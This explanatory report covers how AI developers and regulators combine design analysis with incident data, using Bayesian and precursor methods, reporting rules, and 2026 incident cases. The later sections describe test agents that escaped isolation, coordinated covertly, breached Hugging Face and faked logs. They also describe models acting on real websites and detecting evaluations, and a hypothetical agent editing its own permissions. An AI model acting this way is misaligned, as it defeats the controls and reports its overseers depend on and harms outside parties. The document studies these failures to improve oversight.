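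After the weekend fraud, for example, the retailer might block the exact wording the fraudster used. This would prevent a repeat of that attack but leave the hazard in place, because the agent would still obey other wordings. The company might also spend so much time preventing fraud that nobody checks whether customers are getting the refunds they are owed.

One remedy is to ask how else an event could have turned out. *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* reports that, for their FMEA, fifteen members of a radiotherapy department considered other forms that past events could have taken, whatever the events' actual impact. The Erlangen officer similarly scored severity by the worst plausible outcome rather than by what had happened to the patient.

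People can also apply a lesson too narrowly. In *A Systems Engineering Approach to Safety Performance Indicators and Accident Causality*, Thomas and Malmquist give a simplified example in which the FAA required a correction to the Boeing 787 but not to the Boeing 777. The 777 had already passed certification, and the procedure did not call for re-examining similar aircraft.

### Monitoring assumptions before harm occurs

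Some design assumptions fail long before anyone is hurt. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, although both carried TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid nearby aircraft. Leveson lists three assumptions behind its use: two air traffic controllers would be on duty, pilots would follow TCAS if it contradicted a controller, and airlines would train them to do so. The control center had been working nights with fewer than two controllers on duty for some time, and the airline's training had long been inadequate. Anyone who checked the rosters and training records could have found both problems before the collision.

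Leveson therefore proposes choosing a measurable sign that each safety assumption is failing, and deciding in advance how and when to check for it and what to do if it appears. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, adds a deadline for the response and a named authority responsible for it. In Thomas and Malmquist's cockpit example, the two pilots' flight directors (displays that show how to steer) should go off together, and an airline can check this by comparing their settings in its routine flight data.

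For the refund agent, the analyst might draw up this table:

| Assumption | Sign that it is failing | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The employee reads each large request | The employee approves more than 1 of 20 fake wrongful refunds in a month | The manager reduces the employee's workload within a week |
| Fraudsters cannot reuse an email that works | Three refunds in a day follow emails with nearly the same text | The payment system stops refunds at once, and the weekend contact decides when to restart them |
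| The model is the one the company tested | The supplier reports a new version number | The analyst repeats the 2,000 test emails before the new model answers customers |
| The agent sees only the sender's orders | A draft reply contains an address that is not the sender's | The software holds the reply, and the analyst investigates that day |

If the sign in the second row had been in place in the first year, it could have stopped the weekend attack after three refunds, at a cost of €450 instead of €9,000. A fraudster who varied the wording could avoid it, so the company would still need the daily cap. The fake refunds in the first row have the added advantage of measuring the employee's alertness even in a month when the agent makes no mistakes.

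Deciding what to monitor is harder. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month before it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and none of them helped to predict the loss. Leveson suggests starting with the assumptions and considering every one that could plausibly fail during the system's life, without estimating how likely that is. This prevents people from dismissing a hazard because of a made-up probability. The approach works well for checks that take little effort, such as comparing version numbers, but a company choosing between two expensive safeguards still needs some idea of which failure is more likely.

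There is evidence that the method is practical. At a drinking water plant, a version of it produced 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the staff, and the plant adopted 14. Leveson calls her experience with the method anecdotal, and neither her experience nor the plant's shows that monitoring assumptions prevents accidents.

Monitoring can also fail because of the people who run it. Before the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, the plant's operators turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool. They also raised the temperature alarm's threshold, which removed the early warning. An audit two years earlier had found many of the plant's safety devices inoperable or inadequate, and the company had not made sure they were fixed.

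## How can both kinds of evidence go into one estimate?

The Erlangen department raised its rating for faulty organ outlines by one step, but the new rating was still too low. A company deciding how much to spend on a safeguard needs an estimate that uses all its evidence, from both design and use. The right calculation depends on whether the company has had several incidents, no incidents, or so far only near misses of a possible disaster.

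### Updating a rate when incidents recur

Suppose the supplier of the refund agent has sold it to about thirty shops, which together handle 4 million emails a year. The supplier's analyst wants to know how often a wrongful refund above €200 gets past the employee who must approve it. In tests, the agent proposes such a refund once in every 5,000 emails, and she assumes employees miss 1 in 100 of them. Her design-based estimate is therefore 1 in 500,000 emails, or 2 per million.

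She must also decide how much weight to give this estimate. In Bayesian updating, which revises a probability as evidence comes in, she can treat the estimate as an imaginary record of *a* incidents in *b* emails. If she sets *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 million, the design analysis counts as much as a million emails of experience. If she trusted the analysis more, she could set *a* = 20 and *b* = 10 million, which keeps the same rate but gives it ten times the weight.

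Over the year the shops send her *k* = 6 reports from *E* = 4 million emails. If *r* is the reporting fraction, her updated estimate is

(a + k) / (b + rE)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Before the year starts, the analyst gives each possible rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), which is a gamma distribution. If incidents are independent, the chance of *k* reports at that rate is proportional to λ^k × e^(−rEλ). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *rE* in place of *b*. Its mean is (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *rE*).

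| | Design alone | Shops report everything (r = 1) | Shops report a quarter (r = ¼) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 2 / 1 | (2 + 6) / (1 + 4) | (2 + 6) / (1 + 1) |
| Incidents per million emails | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 90% range | 0.4–4.7 | 0.8–2.6 | 2.0–6.6 |

The same six reports lower the estimate in one case and double it in the other. Public databases can't supply *r*, for the reasons given earlier, but the supplier can measure it by checking every large refund at a few shops and counting how many of the wrongful ones the shops had reported.

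Without such a check, the analyst might treat the two values of *r* as equally likely. The result is then 2.25 per million rather than the midpoint of 2.8, because six reports are 2.7 times as likely under full reporting if the design estimate is about right. She should be wary of this result because it relies on the design estimate to judge how well the shops report. If that estimate is too low, she will mistake poor reporting for safety.

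### Giving an old model version less weight

Now suppose that the shops report everything and that the supplier replaced the underlying model after 3 million emails. The old model let through two wrongful refunds in those 3 million, and the new one let through four in the last million. The analyst can multiply both the old incidents and the old emails by a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

(a + w × k_old + k_new) / (b + r × (w × E_old + E_new))

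| Weight on the old model's record | Calculation | Incidents per million emails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the new model is the same) | (2 + 2 + 4) / (1 + 3 + 1) | 1.6 |
| ½ | (2 + 1 + 4) / (1 + 1.5 + 1) | 2.0 |
| 0 (the old record is irrelevant) | (2 + 0 + 4) / (1 + 0 + 1) | 3.0 |

The weight depends on how alike the analyst judges the two models to be, and she can use the records to inform that judgment. If both models had the same incident rate, there would be about a 4% chance of four or more of the six incidents falling in the last quarter of the emails. She should therefore give the old record little weight. She should also repeat the tests behind her design estimate, since the figure of one proposal in 5,000 came from the old model.

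### Conservative Bayesian inference for clean records

After the retailer restricted the agent's search tool to stop address leaks, its analyst planned to wait for 30,000 replies without a leak, as the rule of three requires. That plan makes no use of what she learned from reading and testing the new code. She could use the updating formula, but with no incidents the answer would depend heavily on the exact curve she started from, and she has no good reason to prefer one curve to another.

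Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires the assessor to state only a limited belief, for example that she is 90% confident the failure rate is below some very low target. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and others developed it for systems such as nuclear protection software. Infinitely many probability curves fit the assessor's statement, and CBI finds the one that justifies the least confidence in the system after the failure-free run.

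Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. Their calculation has four quantities:

- *p* is the death rate the cars must not exceed. They used the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.
- *ε* is the rate the engineers aimed for, which is 100 times lower.
- *θ* is the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the cars meet *ε*.
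- *n* is the number of miles driven without a death.

In the worst case, the cars have a probability *θ* of only just meeting the goal and a probability 1 − *θ* of being very slightly worse than *p*, where a clean record takes longest to expose them. After *n* clean miles, the confidence that the cars are no worse than *p* is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

With *θ* at 90%, the cars need to drive 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, compared with 275 million by the rule of three. Cars with a death rate of *p* would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the original 10% of doubt shrinks to 4.7%. The other 90% shrinks only to 89.3%, because very safe cars would almost certainly drive that distance without a death. The two add up to 94%, and doubt makes up one twentieth of that total, which leaves 95% confidence. With *θ* at 10%,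 the cars need 476 million miles.

The reduction in testing comes entirely from the assumed 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. They also suggest relying on simple backup systems that stop the car without using machine learning. Even so, 90% confidence is a lot to assume for a new kind of car. The method does make the assumption explicit, so a regulator can reject it.

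The retailer's case is easier to defend because the restriction is a few lines of ordinary code. If the analyst is 90% confident that the agent now leaks an address in at most one reply in a million, she needs about 7,500 clean replies to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. Collecting them takes three weeks instead of three months. If she were only 50% confident, she would need about 30,000, the same as before.

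Under the more general version of the CBI formula, a single death would raise the cars' requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because the assessor said only that the rate was probably at or below the goal. In the worst case, that probability can all sit at the lowest rate the calculation allows, one death in 10^15 miles. A death almost rules out a rate that low, and so removes most of the initial confidence that the cars meet the goal. An assessor who can justify a more specific belief will get a less extreme answer.

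Updates are also expensive. Suppose the old version of the car has driven 69 million clean miles and the company releases a new one:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last row requires more miles than the 69 million the old version needed from the start. This is because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the engineers' goal, but believes only that the new version is probably as good as the old one. Past a certain point, more clean miles by the old version even increase the requirement, because in the worst case they are evidence that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one is not. If the engineers can argue for the new version directly, they should do so.

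Choosing pessimistic assumptions by instinct can make an estimate too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst starting belief for one question is not the worst for another, and that reusing it for the other always errs towards optimism. For example, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) had to work out a separate worst case for the chance that software will run for a further period without failing.

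Poor records cause similar trouble. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides when a car should abandon its planned move. Their synthetic log has 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell how many were dangerous. They found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use the data conservatively. The retailer would have the same problem with a log of "four errors" that did not separate refused refunds from payments to fraudsters.

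### Precursor analysis for rare disasters

Nuclear regulators cannot wait for enough meltdowns to estimate risk from meltdowns alone. In 1978 a committee that had reviewed the Reactor Safety Study recommended using the study's methods to analyze real events at power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, the year the reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted.

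NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure, which starts with a model of the plant made of event trees and fault trees. Analysts mark whatever failed in the real event as failed, leave everything else at its usual failure probability, and calculate the chance that the event would have ended in core damage. If a part was broken for a while but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage during that time. An event that scores at least one in a million generally counts as a precursor, and one that scores at least one in a thousand is a "significant" precursor.

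In February 1996 a transformer at the Catawba plant in South Carolina shorted out during a storm and cut off power from the grid. Both emergency generators started, but for almost two and a half hours one of them could not deliver its power. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000. With invented figures, a simplified version of the calculation might look like this:

1 (the grid failed) × 1 (one generator failed) × 1/50 (the other fails too) × 1/10 (the crew does not restore power in time) = 1/500

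The first two numbers come from the incident and the last two from the design model. Before the storm, the first two would also have been small probabilities, so the product would have been tiny.

In 2024 the NRC received 165 event reports from power plants. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), reviewers screened out 141 and analyzed the other 24, nine of which were precursors. An inspection finding added a tenth. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them, both losses of grid power, made up about 65% of the total risk. A count of near misses would have given each of those two the same weight as each of the other 72.

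Analysts can also add up the scores and compare the total with the number of accidents that occurred. The scores of the significant precursors on the NRC's list from 1974 to 1979 sum to 0.95, so the models imply about one core-damage accident in those six years. One occurred, at Three Mile Island, which is not on the list because the core was damaged. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since one accident would be unsurprising if the expected number were anywhere from well below one to about five. Two events, a fire at Browns Ferry (0.4) and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco (0.3), account for three quarters of the sum. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) also reports that the event trees used to assess events from 1969 to 1981 were admittedly less than adequate.

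### Fifty near misses a year

An AI company could do the same with its own near misses. Suppose its coding agents try to delete a customer's live database 50 times a year, and each time the last safeguard, a program that checks permissions, blocks the command. The design analysis says that this check fails once in 1,000 attempts:

50 × 1/1,000 = 0.05 accidents a year, or one in 20 years

Then an engineer notices that the agents can edit the file in which the permissions are stored. An agent that is determined to finish its task might change the file and then delete the database, so one behavior defeats both the agent's own restraint and the check. If this common cause raises the failure rate to once in 50 attempts, the result is

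50 × 1/50 = 1 accident a year

Both calculations use the same number of near misses, so the company's risk estimate depends on whether the design model includes the file.

A year without an accident does little to settle which figure is right. The chance of 50 blocked attempts in a row is 95% if the check fails once in 1,000 times, and 36% if it fails once in 50. If the engineers considered the two rates equally likely beforehand, they should give the higher one a 28% probability afterwards. The expected number of accidents in the following year is then about 0.3, six times the original estimate. Testing would be quicker. If 300 attempts by an agent with access to the file were all blocked, the engineers could rule out a failure rate as high as once in 50, though only for attacks like the ones they tried.

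The 50 near misses may also differ in how likely each was to become an accident. If in one of them the check was switched off for maintenance and an employee happened to notice the command, the chance of an accident might have been one in five. That event would add 0.2 to the year's total, four times as much as the other 49 together at the original failure rate.

### Errors to check for

The easiest mistake is to count the same incident twice. Suppose the supplier's analyst reads the six reports, concludes that employees miss 3% of wrongful refunds instead of 1%, and raises her design estimate from 2 to 6 per million. If she then puts the six reports into the formula, she gets (6 + 6) / (1 + 4), or 2.4 per million instead of 1.6. She can use the reports to revise the design estimate or enter them in the formula, but not both. The NRC has to watch for a subtler form of double counting. Its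 models already allow for the chance that a generator is out for maintenance, so an analyst who marks one as out must remove that allowance.

A combined estimate can also look far more exact than it is. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose multiplying the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the average loss. This usefully separates a system's errors from the controls that stop them. But they illustrate it with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. They put the chance of harm after a failure at 0.9 and the largest possible loss at $500 million, and work backwards:

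440 / (0.9 × 500) = 0.98

They conclude that the installation had a 98% chance of failing. However, the formula needs an average loss that includes installations that go well, and $440 million is the loss from one that failed. Knight Capital would have lost the same amount that morning even if the chance of failure had been one in a thousand.

Conditions also change, often because people respond to incidents. Early comments on the precursor program's first study, published by the NRC, point out that plants fix what went wrong, so probabilities from the 1970s may mean little for equipment redesigned since then. Counting methods can change as well. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2005) reported a statistically significant rise in low-risk precursors. Three of them resulted from the August 2003 blackout, but 20 were identified because of better models and a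 wider selection of events to analyze.

The most serious error in a design model is leaving out the path the accident will take. The 1975 Browns Ferry fire, which an engineer started by using a candle to look for air leaks, has the highest score among the precursors since 1974. Yet in July 2024 most of the NRC's plant models still left out internal fires, internal floods or both, and analysts had to estimate those risks from other documents.

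A low score can have the same cause. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the NRC's list gives that event a 1-in-1,000 chance of core damage. Eighteen months later a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. Events with a 1-in-1,000 chance do occur, but anyone checking the model would want to know whether it included operators cutting back the cooling. Reyes describes precursors as a partial check on the accidents that design models predict. The check works only if analysts compare each event with the model and add what is missing.

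### Use on AI data so far

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have completed any of these calculations with incident data from language models or AI agents. The closest work is on driverless cars, but Zhao and colleagues used hypothetical records of deaths, and Salako and Muhammad used a synthetic log. Srivastava and Sah suggest updating their estimates as incidents accumulate, but they leave testing on real data to later work, and their one case is ordinary trading software.

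Other researchers combine the two kinds of evidence without calculating a rate, as Abraham and colleagues did with their panel of experts. Tang and colleagues had 21 people try their program, which matches incidents to new products. Afterwards, the participants considered a wider range of risks and cited incidents more often to support their judgments. This gives an analyst a better list of hazards, which she needs before she can estimate anything, but no probabilities.

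The first formula needs only addition and division, so the obstacle is missing data. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organizations using AI set up simple channels for reporting near misses, protect the people who report them, and treat the reports as data about the whole system rather than as complaints from individual users. A company that did this could start with its own records, since it already knows how many tasks its agents complete.

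## How do AI developers and regulators join the two?

Large AI developers already use both methods, testing a model before release and recording at least some of what goes wrong later. Laws in the EU, California and New York now require parts of this, but they differ on whether developers must change the risk assessment after an incident. The agent incidents of 2026 were the first serious test of these rules, and California did not require a report on the best-known incident.

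### What the rules require

The EU AI Act joins the two methods most explicitly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9 requires the provider to analyze known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and then evaluate any further risks found in data from actual use. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to report and investigate it, assess its risk and correct the system. Sidhu and colleagues give the reporting deadlines as 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

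Providers do not have to follow the EU AI Act's high-risk rules yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act's duties for general-purpose models already apply. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that explains how to meet these duties. Developers who sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to model how a systemic risk could lead to harm, test for it, estimate its likelihood and severity, and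 keep monitoring after release. They must also revise their risk report if they have reason to believe that an event has undermined it. The code's examples include serious incidents and near misses, even those involving another company's similar model.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must publish a framework for assessing "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. They must review the framework once a year and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use.

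SB 53 does not require a new risk assessment after an incident. However, a developer's framework must describe what would trigger an update, and the developer must comply with its framework, so a company could bind itself to reassess after an incident. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a compliance framework that covers both tests of dangerous capabilities and the response to incidents. This puts the two methods in one document, but joins them only if the results of one have to change the other.

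New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, borrows California's definition of a reportable incident but gives developers less time.

| Rules | First report due | Must an incident lead to a new risk assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes, once the rules apply |
| EU code, general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, if it undermines the existing assessment |
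| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only if the developer's own framework requires it |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | No general duty, as in California |

The retailer with the refund agent has none of these duties, because handling refunds is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses and the retailer did not train the model.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had left off many of the safeguards in its customers' versions to measure the models' full ability. It relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models, and it intended most agents to work separately. In its first statement after the breach, OpenAI (2026) still described the environment as highly isolated.

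Despite the isolation and separation, the agents found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found the shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to a report by the research nonprofit METR, as summarized by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were.

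OpenAI had received several warnings. Its own account supplies most of them, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the alert in June:

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
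| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | The agents continued |
| July 4 | The agents' activity caused an outage | OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI connected it with its own tests on July 20 |

After the outage, an analyst using the nuclear regulator's precursor method would have marked the isolation as failed and asked what else could stop the agents. Very little could, because the customer safeguards were off and the programs that monitor models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, but by July 8 the agents had found another way out.

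A design analysis could have identified the hazard earlier, because an STPA team would have asked what an agent does when it cannot finish its task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told the broadcaster KQED that her work there had included the question of what happens when models become good enough to cheat their way through the infrastructure they run on. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also reports that in April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, and then went further than asked.

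OpenAI has since begun monitoring the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the affected credentials and now alerts its staff to severe warnings within minutes.

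OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so it was testing them on a case whose outcome it already knew. The specialists who judged STPA after studying the 737 MAX crashes did the same. OpenAI cautions that future incidents may look different.

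### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
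- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

The first three don't apply, because nobody died or was hurt and no one has suggested damage near $1 billion. It is less clear whether the last applies. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception, but its report came out on August 26, more than two weeks after Snow's statement.

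Even so, someone would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. That requires a model of how such deception could lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which a count of past incidents cannot provide. Whether such an event enters California's incident record therefore depends on a design-based judgment, which the developer makes first.

OpenAI now wants to expand California's AI law so that developers monitor for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would cover the Hugging Face breach but not an agent that disabled the developer's own monitoring without harming anyone outside the company, which may be the more useful warning.

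### Cases that OpenAI and Anthropic published themselves

In September OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehavior under its new disclosure framework, starting with six. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. On October 16 OpenAI published four more cases, which involved financial, medical and government data. By then it had published 19, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the cases published in October critical but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

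The 19 cases are not enough to conclude that OpenAI's agents behaved much worse in May and June than later. The company was searching its records after the Hugging Face breach, and later events may not have come to light yet. Calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks the agents carried out.

On October 9, Anthropic published a similar account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts the events into four groups: its model Claude ran commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on access to data, and got around the limits of one of its own tools. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

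*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an AI model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic has revised its evaluation process.

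The test's designers had evidently assumed that a model without its practice form would stop, or at least stay inside the exercise. OpenAI's agents had broken the same assumption when they met tasks they could not solve. The application in May was a precursor, and if Anthropic had found it and corrected the test, the 19 applications in August might not have happened. OpenAI's findings about impossible tasks could also have been a warning, but they didn't come out until August 26.

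Another Claude model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticized the delay. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline would have done little to shorten that delay, because it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. A company that searches its logs twice a year could take six months to find an incident and still report it on time.

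US federal agencies have drafted a definition that fits these cases better than California's. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents in the training and testing of advanced agents. According to Hoefer, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The guidance defines near misses separately. Under the guidance, developers should also find the root cause and strengthen controls before a system resumes operation. OpenAI did not complete this step after the July 4 outage.

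### GovAI's proposals

In September 2026, the think tank GovAI published Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which recommends ways to close these gaps. It proposes that developers report near misses as well as incidents, and that the rules cover training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to identify whose agent took a given action, rules on which data to keep, and some legal protection for candid early reports. Follow-up would make sure that developers fix what failed and share the lessons.

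The 2026 cases support most of this list. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule limited to products would not have covered it. Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that the agents were its own, which is a good argument for better identification of agents.

The case for near-miss reporting is also strong, but a reporting duty alone would not have been enough, because a company cannot report a near miss it has not recognized. Some of OpenAI's staff saw the message board in late May, but the company did not understand what it meant. A reporting rule would need triggers that require little judgment, such as any unapproved internet access by a model under test.

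Such triggers could produce more reports than anyone can read. Sidhu and colleagues warn that staff already have to sort and check many automated alerts, and that this will get harder as systems grow. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Developers might also test less if they had to report every bad result, since tests are often meant to make models misbehave.

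A regulator could limit the number of reports by requiring them only when few safeguards were left. Suppose each of ten developers has 1,000 alerts a month. The first safeguard stops the agent in 900 of them, the second in 90, and only the last in 10. If developers reported only those last 10, the regulator would receive 100 reports a month instead of 10,000.

| What developers report | Detailed reports a month |
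|---|---|
| Every alert | 10,000 |
| Alerts that got past the first safeguard | 1,000 |
| Alerts that only the last safeguard stopped | 100 |

Developers could report the other events as monthly totals. A small office could manage a hundred detailed reports, and the US nuclear regulator screens its event reports in much the same way. But the count of remaining safeguards comes from the design analysis. If one behavior can defeat two safeguards together, an event that looks harmless may need a detailed report.

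Liability is a harder objection. It already makes companies reluctant to record incidents, and Hoefer points out that a candid report could help regulators and prosecutors as well as plaintiffs. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. GovAI proposes piloting "safe harbor" arrangements. Aviation's confidential reporting system offers some support for this idea, but it mainly protects individual pilots and mechanics who admit mistakes, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has a weaker claim to leniency. Hugging Face was also a victim and had an interest in finding out what happened. A reasonable compromise would keep the report out of court but let victims sue using other evidence.

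The voluntary system of independent investigation has already shown its limits. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behavior in the Hugging Face case with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. That period excludes both late May, when the team saw the message board, and the alert of July 19. The investigators could explain a good deal about the agents but very little about why the company had missed the warnings.

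Anthropic has faced similar questions about its own hacking cases, which PBS reported on in the summer in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. In a later letter from Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked the company for the second time whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before July 23, noting that its first reply had not addressed the question. An investigator with legal powers could have required an answer the first time.

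Compulsory investigations would be slow and expensive, and few people outside the companies have the skills to conduct them. GovAI would limit them to sufficiently serious events, which reduces the cost but requires someone to judge severity before the investigation begins. In 2025 California's legislators removed a milder form of outside scrutiny, independent audits starting in 2030, from SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

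### When a model suspects a test

Incident reports would matter less if pre-release tests reliably predicted how a model behaves in use. For that, the model must behave the same way in tests as in use, and many models can now tell, or at least guess, that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

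Suppose testers run 1,000 such cases and the model behaves well in all of them. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. But if the model considered in 960 cases that it might be in a test, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it does not consider this. For those 40 cases, the upper limit is 3 in 40, or 7.5%, which is 25 times higher.

The 7.5% is a cautious figure, because a model that suspects a test may behave no differently. The situation could also be worse, since the model may have suspected a test in some of the 40 cases without writing it down. The institute found that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Matias and Zhang argue that training by reward gives models an incentive to mislead both testers and incident investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimize the problem. If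 they are right, investigators who rely on an agent's explanation of an incident may be misled.

Models do not always behave better when they know they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test, and they took risks to pass it. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in that test more than a hundredfold. A tester who saw only the original set-up would therefore have greatly overestimated the danger to ChatGPT's users, while testing only the ChatGPT set-up would have missed the danger inside OpenAI.

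### Should rules wait for evidence of harm?

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to undergo yearly outside audits, and to have a way to shut their models down. No AI system had caused such a disaster, so the case for the bill had to rest on what the technology might become able to do. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and Newsom vetoed it.

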